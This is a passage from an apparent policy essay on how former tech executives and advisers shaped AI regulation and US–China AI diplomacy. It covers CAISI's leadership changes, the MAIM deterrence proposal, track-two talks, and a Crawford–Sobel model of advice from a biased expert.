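Even a sincere call for strict rules can help the companies that are already ahead. In 2025 Sacks publicly accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture, as 404 Media reported. This is Stigler's argument, and it deserves serious consideration whatever Sacks's interests were.

Much of the cost of following a rule doesn't depend on a company's size. If safety tests, lawyers and paperwork cost every developer $5 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue would spend half. Licensing can be worse for newcomers because they may have to wait for permission while established companies keep selling.

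Companies have sometimes acted as this theory predicts. In May 2023, when OpenAI was well ahead of most competitors, its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to the US Senate that the government license powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. A critic could say he supported licensing only while it was a distant prospect that made his company look responsible.

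Supporters of safety laws reply that many of these laws leave small developers alone. SB 1047 would have applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. SB 53, a weaker law that California passed in 2025, puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk only if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, which very few companies can afford.

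This reply works well for start-ups with ten employees, but less well for a company like Mistral, which is big enough to worry the leaders and may soon cross a threshold. That would explain Mistral's lobbying over the AI Act. Small companies could also suffer indirectly if a law discouraged large developers from releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and build on.

Open-weight models are a useful test of the charge against Anthropic, because they compete with the models it sells. In July 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict them. Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). That fits the theory that Anthropic wants rules that hurt cheaper rivals. But other laboratories also make money from models that nobody can download, and they signed. If the commercial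 interest were the whole explanation, some of them should have refused as well. (Huang had an interest too, since people who run open-weight models need chips.)

The fight over SB 1047 supports the same conclusion. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, while Anthropic said, after amendments, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Most of these large companies did not act as though the bill would protect them from competition.

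Strict rules can still favor incumbents. A federal license with no exemption for small developers, for example, would greatly benefit the leading laboratories, even if Hinton and Coxon supported it for good reasons. An official trying to judge whether a proposal protects incumbents will learn much more from who pays for it and how easily a new company could comply than from the career of the person proposing it.

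### Collin Burns and the leadership of CAISI

The Trump administration judged one insider by his career. In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to run CAISI, the US testing agency. Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and then, from December 2024, at Anthropic. He was unusually well qualified because his research included how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

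The Washington Post reported that Burns was forced out after four days. According to MeriTalk's summary of the Post's account, officials asked him to resign because the White House had realized that he used to work for Anthropic. The Commerce Department gave a milder account to the conservative site The Daily Signal. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that Burns was still being onboarded when the department selected Chris Fall instead. An official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in a different direction.

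The accounts are closer than they sound, since someone in his first week is usually still being onboarded, but they differ over who made the decision and why. The Post's version seems more likely because only it gives a reason. Hegseth had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk less than two months earlier. It is strange, though, that the White House didn't already know about the job, since Burns's LinkedIn profile listed it. Perhaps the Commerce Department knew but didn't think to mention it.

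Burns did have a conflict of interest. CAISI tests models from Anthropic and its competitors, and a director who had just left Anthropic might have been too lenient with the company. He could have left those tests to his staff, although that would have been awkward at an agency that deals with so few companies. Britain's institute has managed something similar with its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who also came from the AI labs.

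The administration was far more patient with officials who owned shares. Sacks received waivers, and Michael kept his stake in xAI for months while the Pentagon was buying from it. Neither account of Burns's removal says that he owned Anthropic shares or that anyone offered him the chance to sell them. If the Post is right, the White House objected mainly to his connection with a company it was fighting, rather than to an ordinary conflict of interest.

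Fall came from outside the AI industry. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit research organization. He resigned on July 20, after three months in the job. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns*), but the department hadn't said so when it announced him as the next director. Arvind Raman, who already ran CAISI's parent agency, took over as acting head. He had previously been dean of engineering at Purdue University (NIST, 2026).

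CAISI had other troubles that year. Sam Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said that the administration had barred the agency's staff from attending meetings and publishing research, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM #3*. By October CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, describes a plan to move three of the agency's senior officials to the White House because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

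One of the two people the agency's senior staff were due to report to was Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser and a former executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. The White House planned this even though it had apparently rejected a director because he came from a different AI company.

### What a career predicts

Breton's case shows that former insiders don't always want lighter rules. How often they want stricter ones is much harder to tell from the people discussed here, who are famous and were chosen partly because their positions differ. Reporters are also far more likely to write about a Google scientist who leaves and warns of disaster than about one who leaves and thinks everything is fine. A fair estimate would need a full list of former technology executives in advisory posts and a record of what each supported.

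Former insiders' careers did partly predict their attitudes to growth. Schmidt, Sacks and Clifford were all technology investors, and all three worked on plans for governments to fund AI or use much more of it. But they disagreed about testing AI. Clifford helped to build an institute for it, while Sacks resisted even a voluntary system that might become compulsory. An official who hires an investor should therefore expect enthusiasm for AI, but ask what the investor thinks about safety rules.

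Share ownership was a poor guide to who wanted strict rules. Breton sold his shares and Hinton kept his, and both supported binding laws. A person's former employer might be a better guide when companies disagree as openly as Anthropic and its rivals do, but some people, like Coxon, leave a company because they disagree with it. The White House may have assumed that Burns shared Anthropic's views, but he was gone from CAISI before he could do anything there that would have confirmed it.

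## What have their books and diplomacy changed?

Henry Kissinger wrote *Genesis* with Schmidt and Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft. It came out in November 2024, a year after Kissinger died at the age of 100. The book contains few proposals that a legislator could turn into a bill. *Genesis* argues that AI will soon outdo people at much of what they consider distinctively human, and that people must then either change themselves to keep up or make AI more like them. It mostly favors the second course, and recommends that developers train AI to follow both written laws and doxa, a word from sociology for the unwritten, shared sense of right and wrong that people absorb.

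The book argues that Washington needs continuing negotiations with Beijing on AI, like those it held with Moscow on nuclear weapons, according to Russia Matters' *AI in the Context of Great Power Competition* (2024). Schmidt discussed the book at Harvard that month with Graham Allison, a political scientist. Both said the two countries could agree to keep people in charge of decisions to use weapons and of any AI that can improve itself.

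Schmidt had a business interest in the subject, having founded a company to build AI-guided drones for Ukraine. At Harvard, he pointed to Ukraine's drones as the future of war while calling for a ban on weapons that decide for themselves. Such a ban might not hurt a company whose drones keep a human operator, so it is hard to say whether his business interest would have led him to support or oppose it. The listing for Commonwealth Club's *Craig Mundie with Sam Altman* identifies Mundie as president of Mundie & Associates, but that title doesn't show who his clients were. Kissinger's consulting firm had advised large companies for decades.

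### Licenses and sabotage

Mustafa Suleyman co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and was chief executive of Inflection AI, a chatbot start-up, when he published *The Coming Wave* (2023) with Michael Bhaskar. He thinks that powerful technologies nearly always spread, and he calls the effort to keep control of them containment. He wants governments to license the most capable AI systems, let outsiders audit them, hire engineers who can build the technology, and tax automation more heavily. He also thinks governments could slow AI down while safety research catches up, because only a few companies can make advanced chips. *The AI Power Paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) also proposes new international bodies, including a scientific panel like the one on climate change.

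Licensing might have protected Inflection from smaller competitors, though Inflection would have needed licenses too. In July 2023, Inflection was one of seven companies that made voluntary safety promises at the White House, so Suleyman was dealing with the government as an executive before his book came out.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is much more alarming. Schmidt wrote it with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale AI at the time. Their best-known proposal concerns deterrence. They argue that if the United States were close to building an AI that could improve itself and give the country a decisive military lead, China could not safely let that happen. China would probably start by hacking the project and corrupting its data, and if that failed, it might bomb the data centers. American leaders would know this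 and would not try to build such an AI, and Chinese leaders would hold back for the same reason.

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The paper argues that MAIM already roughly describes the situation. It asks governments to make MAIM more stable by telling rivals which projects would provoke an attack, spying well enough to know what the other side is building, and putting large data centers far from cities. It also recommends more conventional measures, such as keeping advanced chips and trained models away from terrorists and building more chips and drones at home.

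The main objection is that neither side can see the other's progress clearly enough for MAIM to work. *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023) had already explained that inspectors can count nuclear weapons because they are physical objects, while AI advances in people's minds and in laboratories, where a rival has trouble observing it. A government that waits for proof may act too late, and one that acts on a guess may start a war over a data center that posed no threat. MAIM also depends on a believable threat to strike first, which mutual assured destruction discouraged. Supporters reply that the largest data centers are hard to hide and that information leaks from AI companies.

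Anthropic's Mythos model was a partial test of the idea that a conspicuous lead in AI would provoke sabotage, because it gave the United States such a lead in April 2026. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official interviewed for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), said the model impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair." Beijing publicly responded by agreeing to talks. Sabotage could have happened in secret, and Mythos may not have been powerful enough to provoke it. But neither government had said how powerful a model would have to be to do so, so the case mostly supports the critics.

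All three authors had ties to AI companies. Hendrycks advised Scale AI and Elon Musk's xAI. Scale AI announced a Pentagon contract for AI planning tools in the same week that the paper came out. The call for drones suited Schmidt's business. Financial interest is a much weaker explanation for the deterrence proposal, since warning that enemies might bomb data centers doesn't help sell data centers. The authors also opposed a crash government program to build superintelligence, modeled on the Manhattan Project, even though such a program would presumably have needed a lot of training data from Scale AI.

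### Where the ideas turned up

The closest match between one of these authors' proposals and an official decision came in October 2023. Writing in the Financial Times, Schmidt and Suleyman called for an expert panel on AI safety, modeled on the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. About a week later Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, proposed a global panel to report on the state of AI science, also inspired by the climate panel. Governments at the Bletchley Park summit backed the plan, which produced the International AI Safety Report. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading Chinese foreign policy institute, cited the report as evidence that managing AI's risks had become a global issue, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

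But a week is too short for a newspaper article to produce a government proposal. Matt Clifford and his colleagues had been preparing the summit since August, and France and Canada had suggested an international AI panel on the same model in 2018. Schmidt and Suleyman probably either strengthened a plan that officials already had or had heard about it before writing the article. Schmidt had also invested in Suleyman's company, Inflection.

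It is also hard to tell whether the chip proposals in *Superintelligence Strategy* influenced policy. In March 2025 the paper suggested building security features into chips that would let governments locate them. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to require location checks in May, and the AI Action Plan recommended exploring them in July. But researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had published a detailed report on such features in January 2024. A bill that copied an unusual detail from *Superintelligence Strategy* would be much better evidence of its influence than a bill on the same subject.

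Shared phrases can be even more misleading. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said in May 2026 that talks with China would aim at "halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to groups outside government control. That resembles the language of *Superintelligence Strategy*, but people who compare AI with nuclear weapons often talk about proliferation. In November 2025 Trump launched a program of AI for science called the Genesis Mission. Kissinger's last book was also called *Genesis*, but Trump's order compared the program with the Manhattan Project, a model that Schmidt and his co-authors had warned against for superintelligence.

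Otherwise, much of the books' visible effect was publicity. Bill Gates called *The Coming Wave* his favorite book on AI. Mundie discussed *Genesis* on stage with OpenAI's chief executive, and Schmidt discussed it at the Nixon Library. Officials may have read the books and changed their minds, but *Genesis* in particular has so few specific recommendations that a researcher would struggle to recognize its influence in a law.

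### Kissinger's last project

Kissinger, unlike other authors, could put his ideas to China's leader in person. Xi Jinping received him in Beijing on July 20, 2023, and told him that China and the United States were "once more at a crossroads," as Hong Kong Free Press' *China's leader Xi Jinping hails old friend Henry Kissinger in Beijing meeting* (2023) reported. They met in the villa where Kissinger had negotiated with Premier Zhou Enlai in 1971. Kissinger later said that his hosts had treated him better than they treated serving American officials that summer, according to Peking University.

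Schmidt had guided Kissinger through the technology for years. Schmidt (2022) had also written that rivals "should explore limits on AI capabilities" even as they compete. The Nixon Foundation says that Kissinger, at 100, was trying to start AI arms limitation talks between the two countries. It is less clear what Schmidt and Mundie did for that effort beyond writing and thinking with him.

Kissinger and Allison set out the plan in Foreign Affairs on October 13, 2023. They rejected Musk's call for a pause in AI development because no great power had ever given up a technology that a rival might use against it. Instead they wanted Joe Biden and Xi to talk privately about AI around a summit in San Francisco that November, each explaining how he saw the risks and what he was doing about them. A group of American and Chinese scientists would then advise both leaders, on the model of track-two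 diplomacy.

At home, they wanted a national commission, modeled on Schmidt's, to propose mandatory safeguards, including a requirement that companies test new models for extreme risks before releasing them. Its members would include "distinguished nonpartisan former leaders in the private sector," so the plan would have given people like Schmidt another official role. It would also have imposed stricter rules on their old companies than his commission had proposed.

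Biden and Xi did discuss AI that November in Woodside, California, and agreed to government talks. Kissinger may well have helped, since Xi had listened to him in July and he had told visitors from Peking University that the article was meant as advice for the summit. But the leaders adopted only the most general part of the plan. They didn't appoint the group of scientists, and nobody set up the commission. Other people also claim some of the credit for the agreement (see the unofficial talks described below).

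Chinese distrust of American motives was an obstacle to this diplomacy. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* asked whether Washington could persuade Beijing to help control dangerous AI while using export controls to keep advanced chips out of China. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later said that the Chinese naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

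### Mundie's referee for AI

After Kissinger's death, Mundie continued this work with more technical ideas. He explained them to Thomas Friedman, a columnist who calls him a friend and tutor, for Friedman's 2025 New York Times column *The one danger that should unite the US and China*. Mundie thinks that people are too slow to supervise AI and that only AI can regulate it. He therefore wants the United States and China to install what he calls a trust adjudicator in every product that uses AI. The adjudicator would check each of the product's actions beforehand against the laws of the country it was in. Where no law applied, it would use doxa, the unwritten principles described in *Genesis*.

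Mundie and some colleagues had tried a small version of this by training a language model on 200 fables from two countries to give it some basic moral reasoning. He called the results promising. To build the full version, he proposed three US–China working groups, one each for technology, law and diplomacy. Under his proposal, other countries could trade AI products with the two powers only if they accepted the same system.

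A serious weakness of the idea is that China and the United States, which don't trust each other's phones, would have to trust shared software that could stop any machine in either country, including weapons and power stations. Each would suspect the other of hiding a back door in it. Differences between their laws would also cause trouble. Both countries ban theft, but they disagree about criticizing the government, so an adjudicator that enforced local law would presumably have to enforce censorship in China.

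By May 2026 Mundie was asking for much less. In a second column, *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe* (The New York Times, 2026), he urged the two countries to cooperate "if only on this narrow issue" of cyberattacks by small groups using the newest models. He had also been meeting people from Tsinghua University and large Chinese AI companies to discuss the safety of frontier models, technical guardrails and strategic stability, according to Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders' summit*.

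Mundie told Friedman that the Chinese participants in his talks often seemed far more worried about AI than people in American industry or government. That may be true of the people he meets, but American officials who met Chinese officials got nearly the opposite impression.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua talks

Scholars and former officials had been holding similar talks since October 2019, when the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy began a track-two dialogue on AI and national security. They had held 11 rounds by January 2025, when participants described the work in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense, led the American side. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, had agreed to the project when Brookings proposed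 it.

The two teams first found that they used words differently, so they wrote a glossary of AI terms and published it in August 2024. They also discussed how to identify targets, obey international law and keep people in control of nuclear launches. Xiao Qian of the Tsinghua center thought they had built trust among the experts but conceded that tension between the governments had limited their progress.

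These talks had business ties, though former technology executives did not run them. The Minderoo Foundation funded them. Its founder, Andrew Forrest, made his fortune selling iron ore, mostly to China, and would lose a great deal in a US–China war. Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks at Brookings, has since become head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several leading AI companies set up.

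Another series of unofficial talks, which took up AI around 2018, shows how such meetings can be useful. In one exercise, participants imagined that a faulty algorithm had caused one fictional country's weapon to kill another's pilot. They soon realized that nobody would believe the death was an accident without good records of how the weapon had been tested. In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, a former American official said the exercise showed the Chinese side why general principles weren't enough. He also recalled a Chinese official suggesting, perhaps as a joke, that 75% safety would be acceptable.

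The American participants met Pentagon officials before their May 2024 session in Thailand and planned to meet them again afterward, which gave the unofficial talks a channel to government. One participant was Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had directed the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. Former officials like him can call their old colleagues. Mundie and Schmidt know more about how AI companies work, but defense officials may find it easier to use advice from someone who used to do their job.

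R. David Edelman, who takes part in the Brookings talks, gave a sensible account of their value in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Officials rarely have time to discuss one subject for a hundred hours. Outsiders can do that and suggest where the two countries' policies might overlap. Governments can deny any connection with the results, which makes the talks possible but their influence very hard to prove.

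### Geneva and the nuclear statement

The first official US–China meeting on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024, and it went badly. Singer (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the American delegation brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese delegation brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift export controls. Four people who attended said the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the meeting produced no joint statement or specific project, though both governments described it politely.

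Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits the Brookings–Tsinghua talks with helping to lay the groundwork for the official US–China meeting in Geneva. But Ryan Hass, who leads the China center at Brookings and takes part in the talks, called that meeting "shambolic." Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* reported that American AI companies, including OpenAI, had also met Chinese experts in Geneva twice in 2023. Despite all this unofficial contact, the two governments evidently had different ideas of what the official meeting was for.

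Six months later, in Peru, Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This is the most important official text that anyone has connected with the unofficial talks. Kahl said the Brookings teams had agreed on the same principle and were proud that the presidents endorsed it. Forrest went further, saying the agreement "came from the publication of a common glossary." *AI Safety in China* instead traces the agreement to the official Geneva meeting.

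Neither explanation is needed for the American half of the agreement, because the US government had already promised in 2022 to keep a human involved in every nuclear launch decision, and American officials had publicly urged China to make the same promise in May 2024. China's agreement was new. Unofficial talks could have contributed to it, because Fu Ying and her colleagues have good access to the Chinese government and had spent five years discussing the subject with Americans. But showing that the talks did contribute would require Chinese records or a Chinese official willing to talk. Forrest's claim about the glossary relies only on the order of events, and the glossary came out just three months before the agreement.

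The evidence about Woodside is a little better. An American participant in the Thailand talks told DefenseScoop that AI probably wouldn't have been on the leaders' list in November 2023 without track-two work, since officials first had to feel comfortable recommending it. He was speaking anonymously about his own project, but he did explain how it could have influenced the agenda. Kissinger's supporters could give an equally plausible account of the July visit. The Biden administration also had its own reasons to discuss AI, having just issued a long executive order on it. All of these may have helped, but nobody can say how much.

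### The talks of 2026

When Trump returned to office, Sullivan advised Trump's team to continue the dialogue but found them uninterested. More than two years passed without official talks. Unofficial talks multiplied, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organization, counted 12 between China and the West, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. The lack of official talks despite this activity suggests that unofficial diplomacy does not easily move governments.

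Mythos seems to have changed Trump's mind. American officials said that alarm over the model in both capitals prompted quiet discussions before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Anthropic had warned the administration about Mythos. Bessent, who was already worried about the banks, led the American side in planning the talks, and Liao Min, a Chinese vice finance minister, worked on them for Beijing. Both were finance officials, who wouldn't have been the main audience for years of talks about military AI. Anthropic, an active company with a dangerous product, apparently made more progress in a month than former executives had in two years.

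Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a government dialogue on AI. About a week earlier, Mundie had called for cooperation on cyberattacks in his column, and Bessent's stated aim was similar. But both governments were already considering talks when Mundie made his appeal, and others in the industry, as well as Xiao in Beijing, were also recommending narrow agreements. Mundie was right about what the governments would accept, but that doesn't mean he persuaded them.

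Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks. On September 3, Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) still described a long gap since the last official dialogue. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two sides discussed AI during trade consultations later that month. On September 25, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents.

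Quotations in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show that the Chinese and American texts are nearly identical, except that the American text uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence," where the Chinese text uses "AI." Neither text explains what counts as an incident. Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

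Xiao had recommended an incident channel in May, among other things. But according to American accounts of the Woodside meeting, Xi and his foreign minister already seemed to want an emergency line for AI in 2023, almost three years before the announcement, so it is hard to credit the channel to her or to the Brookings talks. The September text does not include Mundie's trust adjudicator or his three working groups.

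On November 11 the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted Bessent as saying the dialogue had begun. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Schmidt and Allison had asked for something very similar at Harvard two years before, but many others had too, and the Pentagon has had a policy on human judgment in the use of autonomous weapons since 2012.

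### Jacob Helberg and Pax Silica

Jacob Helberg negotiates for the US government, so he doesn't need to persuade it to adopt his proposals. He worked at Google on countering foreign interference, wrote a book about technological conflict with China, and later advised Palantir's chief executive. He also served on the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In November 2024 the commission recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. Schmidt, who like Helberg had worked at Google and wanted to beat China, argued against this proposal four months later with Hendrycks and Wang. They said China would see the program and respond.

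As under secretary of state, Helberg led the work on Pax Silica, a set of agreements about the supply chain for AI. The State Department launched it in December 2025, and Japan, South Korea and Australia were among the first to sign. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026. The members promise to cooperate on minerals, chip manufacturing, energy and data centers, and to depend less on suppliers that could cut them off for political reasons, mainly China. The declaration isn't binding and sets no rules for testing AI models. It could still affect safety policy, since any future effort to control who gets advanced chips would need the cooperation of the countries that make the chips and the machines that produce them.

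Helberg's influence is easier to see than Mundie's, but it has limits. The Biden administration had already organized allies around minerals and chips, and another under secretary would probably have continued that work under a different name. Palantir sells software and has no obvious stake in a minerals agreement, though more data centers in friendly countries could bring it customers.

Pax Silica also makes Mundie's project harder. He wanted the United States and China to design a system of trusted AI together and then invite everyone else to join. Helberg has been building a trusted group without China, while Bessent talks to Beijing about the dangers the two countries share. Both efforts can continue as long as the talks stay narrow. But the Chinese delegation in Geneva spent much of its time on export controls, and China will have at least as much reason to complain if Pax Silica works.

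## When is a biased expert better than no expert?

An official who consults a former technology executive often suspects that he wants laxer rules than she does. She can still learn from him, but how much depends on how far apart their aims are. Economists have derived this result from a simple model and used the model to study when she should listen to him, let him decide or ignore him.

### Why the adviser can't be precise

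The model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). Suppose an official must choose how strict to make a testing rule for frontier AI, on a scale from 0 to 1. The right strictness is equally likely to lie anywhere on the scale. Only the adviser knows it, and he wants a rule laxer than the right one by b, his bias. The official knows b. Her loss is the square of the distance between the rule she picks and the right one, so an error twice as large is four times as bad. The adviser can tell her anything he likes, and she can't check it.

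Suppose b is 0.05 and the right strictness is 0.60. If the official believed any number she heard, the adviser would say 0.55 and get exactly the rule he wants. She knows this, so she would add 0.05 to his figure. He would expect that and say 0.50, she would add more, and so on, so she can't rely on any exact number he gives.

She can believe a less precise answer. For example, he might say only whether the right strictness is low (0 to 0.53), medium (0.53 to 0.87) or high (0.87 to 1), and she would then pick the middle of that range, which is 0.27, 0.70 or 0.93. If the right strictness is 0.70, he would like a rule of 0.65. Saying "medium" gets him 0.70, while saying "low" would get him 0.27, which is much too lax even for him, so he tells the truth. He would still like to understate the strictness slightly, but with only three possible answers, any lie would change the rule by a lot.

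This works only if the adviser is indifferent between the two neighboring answers at each boundary. For example, when the right strictness is 0.53, he wants 0.48, which is halfway between 0.27 and 0.70. It follows from this condition that each range is 4b longer than its stricter neighbor. An adviser who prefers lax rules can therefore be more precise when he recommends strict ones.

Because the ranges keep getting longer, only a few of them fit on the scale. The number of ranges, N, is the largest whole number for which 2N(N−1)b is below 1, a condition that economists still use, for instance in *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication* (2026). The official's average squared error within a range is its length squared, divided by 12. Averaged over the whole scale, her expected loss is

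1/(12N²) + b²(N²−1)/3.

The first part is what she loses because the adviser can give only N answers, and the second is what she also loses because the ranges are unequal in length. With no adviser, she would pick 0.5 and expect to lose 1/12, or about 0.083.

The formula assumes that the two of them manage to communicate as well as they can. As *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) points out, there is always another equilibrium in which the adviser babbles and the official ignores him. Crawford and Sobel showed, under some further assumptions, that both people would prefer the most informative equilibrium if they could choose before the adviser learned the facts. (One of their proofs contained mistakes, which Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired without changing the theorem.)

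The adviser also suffers when the official doesn't believe him. His expected loss is hers plus b², a total of 0.018 when b is 0.05. If he could commit to telling her the exact truth, he would lose only 0.0025. An adviser with a small bias should therefore welcome anything that makes him more credible.

### Three advisers

If the official lets the adviser decide, he sets every rule too lax by b, and she loses b². The table compares this loss with her loss when she takes his advice and when she has no adviser.

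| Adviser's bias (b) | Ranges he can report | Loss with advice | Loss if he decides | Loss with no adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.04 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.09 | 0.083 |

With a bias of 0.05, advice removes about four-fifths of the loss. With a bias of 0.2, the two ranges run from 0 to 0.9 and from 0.9 to 1. One time in ten, the adviser tells the official that the rule should be extremely strict, and the rest of the time she learns only that it needn't be. Once his bias reaches 0.25, he can't credibly tell her anything.

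In this model, advice alone never makes the official worse off, because she knows the adviser's bias and can ignore what he says. But if the bias, b, is more than about 0.29, letting him decide leaves her worse off than having no adviser. An official who believes everything her adviser tells her has in effect handed him the decision, even if she formally makes it.

The model also assumes that the rule the adviser wants depends on the facts. Some people would oppose any testing rule, whatever the tests found. Asking them for advice would be like a firm asking the job applicants in an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture whether they are good employees. The applicants would all say yes, so the firm would learn nothing.

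### Letting the adviser decide

In the first two cases, the official does better by letting the adviser decide than by listening to him and deciding herself. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows more generally that delegation beats advice as long as the conflict of interest isn't too large compared with the official's uncertainty.

She can do better by handing the decision to a slightly biased adviser, even though she can't trust him to report a number. If she keeps control, she loses most of what he knows, and that hurts her more than his bias would. When b is 0.01, for example, her loss is 0.0033 if she takes advice and 0.0001 if she hands over the decision. For small biases, the loss from advice is roughly b/3, while the loss from handing over is b², which shrinks much faster as b falls. In this example, handing over is better whenever the adviser has anything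 credible to say. When N is 2, for instance, the loss with advice is 1/48 + b², which is more than b² for any b.

Dessein's result depends on details of the model that often don't hold in government, so it doesn't show that governments should let technology investors write AI policy.

Under squared loss, a rule that is too lax is as bad as one that is equally too strict, but the adviser always errs on the lax side. If lax errors counted three times as much as strict ones, handing the decision to the adviser would beat deciding alone only up to a bias of about 0.21, instead of 0.29. People who worry about catastrophes from frontier AI would probably give lax errors even more weight.

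Many decisions about AI are yes-or-no questions, such as whether to allow a chip sale or sign an order. *Accept or Reject* finds that if the official has no information of her own, asking for advice and delegating the decision lead to the same outcome. The adviser recommends every project he wants approved, including some that look rather bad for her, and she approves them all because the projects he recommends are worth approving on average. A more biased adviser gets more bad projects approved.

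Delegating a decision to an adviser also affects what he learns. Deimen and Szalay (2017) modeled an expert who chooses what to study. If he will make the decision himself, he studies what matters to him. If he has to persuade someone else, she will discount advice based on that research, so in some cases he studies questions that are equally useful to both of them. In those cases, she does better by asking for his advice than by letting him decide. For example, an investor with full control of testing policy might mainly study what tests cost start-ups, but he would need to know something about cyberattacks to convince a security official.

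The official can also hand over part of the decision. Suppose she lets an adviser with a bias of 0.3 choose any rule with a strictness of at least 0.3. Her expected loss is 0.054, compared with 0.09 if he could choose any rule at all and 0.083 if she decided alone. A legislature can do something similar by writing a minimum testing requirement into law and leaving the rest to an expert agency. But the best minimum depends on the expert's bias, so the legislature needs to know roughly how large that bias is.

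Dessein found that an official who keeps a veto over an expert's decisions usually does worse than one who gives up control completely, unless the conflict between the official's interests and the expert's is extreme. The complete delegation in his model is rare in government because presidents and ministers can nearly always overrule their advisers.

In *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) tested some of this on people in a laboratory game. A manager had to choose one of three projects, but only a worker knew which was best. In three of the four possible situations, the same project was best for both. In the fourth, the manager's favorite gave her 120 points and the worker 10, the worker's favorite gave him 120 and her 10, and a compromise gave them 80 each. The manager could ask for the worker's advice, let him choose, or rule out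 some projects and let him choose from the rest.

The workers almost always told the truth when their interests matched the manager's, and distorted it when their interests differed. Their advice was more informative than the simplest version of the theory predicts. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that part of the reason could be a few credulous managers, who give even a calculating worker a reason to keep his messages meaningful. Managers often kept the decision for themselves. How well interests matched had no clear effect on whether managers delegated, but those who did ruled out more projects when conflict was more likely.

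The formulas may therefore understate how useful advice is. But the experiment is weak evidence of how honest a former executive would be, because its participants had no fund, former employer or reputation to protect.

### When the official doesn't know the bias

Officials rarely know the size of an adviser's bias, b. David Sacks's public filings, for example, omitted the value of the stakes he kept, and even a full list wouldn't have revealed his beliefs.

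Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, studied a similar problem with financial analysts. Some analysts want to inform investors and others want to push up a share price, and investors can't tell which kind they are reading. If investors have any doubt about an analyst's incentives, he cannot convey everything he knows. Under certain conditions an honest analyst can credibly report bad news, but he can never credibly report good news, because a dishonest one would say the same thing.

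Officials who suspect former executives of wanting lax rules will tend to believe one who asks for strict rules. That is reasonable, but it's unfair to an honest adviser who has good reason to think a proposed test is useless. Officials won't fully believe him, and the government may adopt the test anyway. He would benefit if officials could find out what he owns and whom he hopes to work for, although experiments on disclosure have had mixed results.

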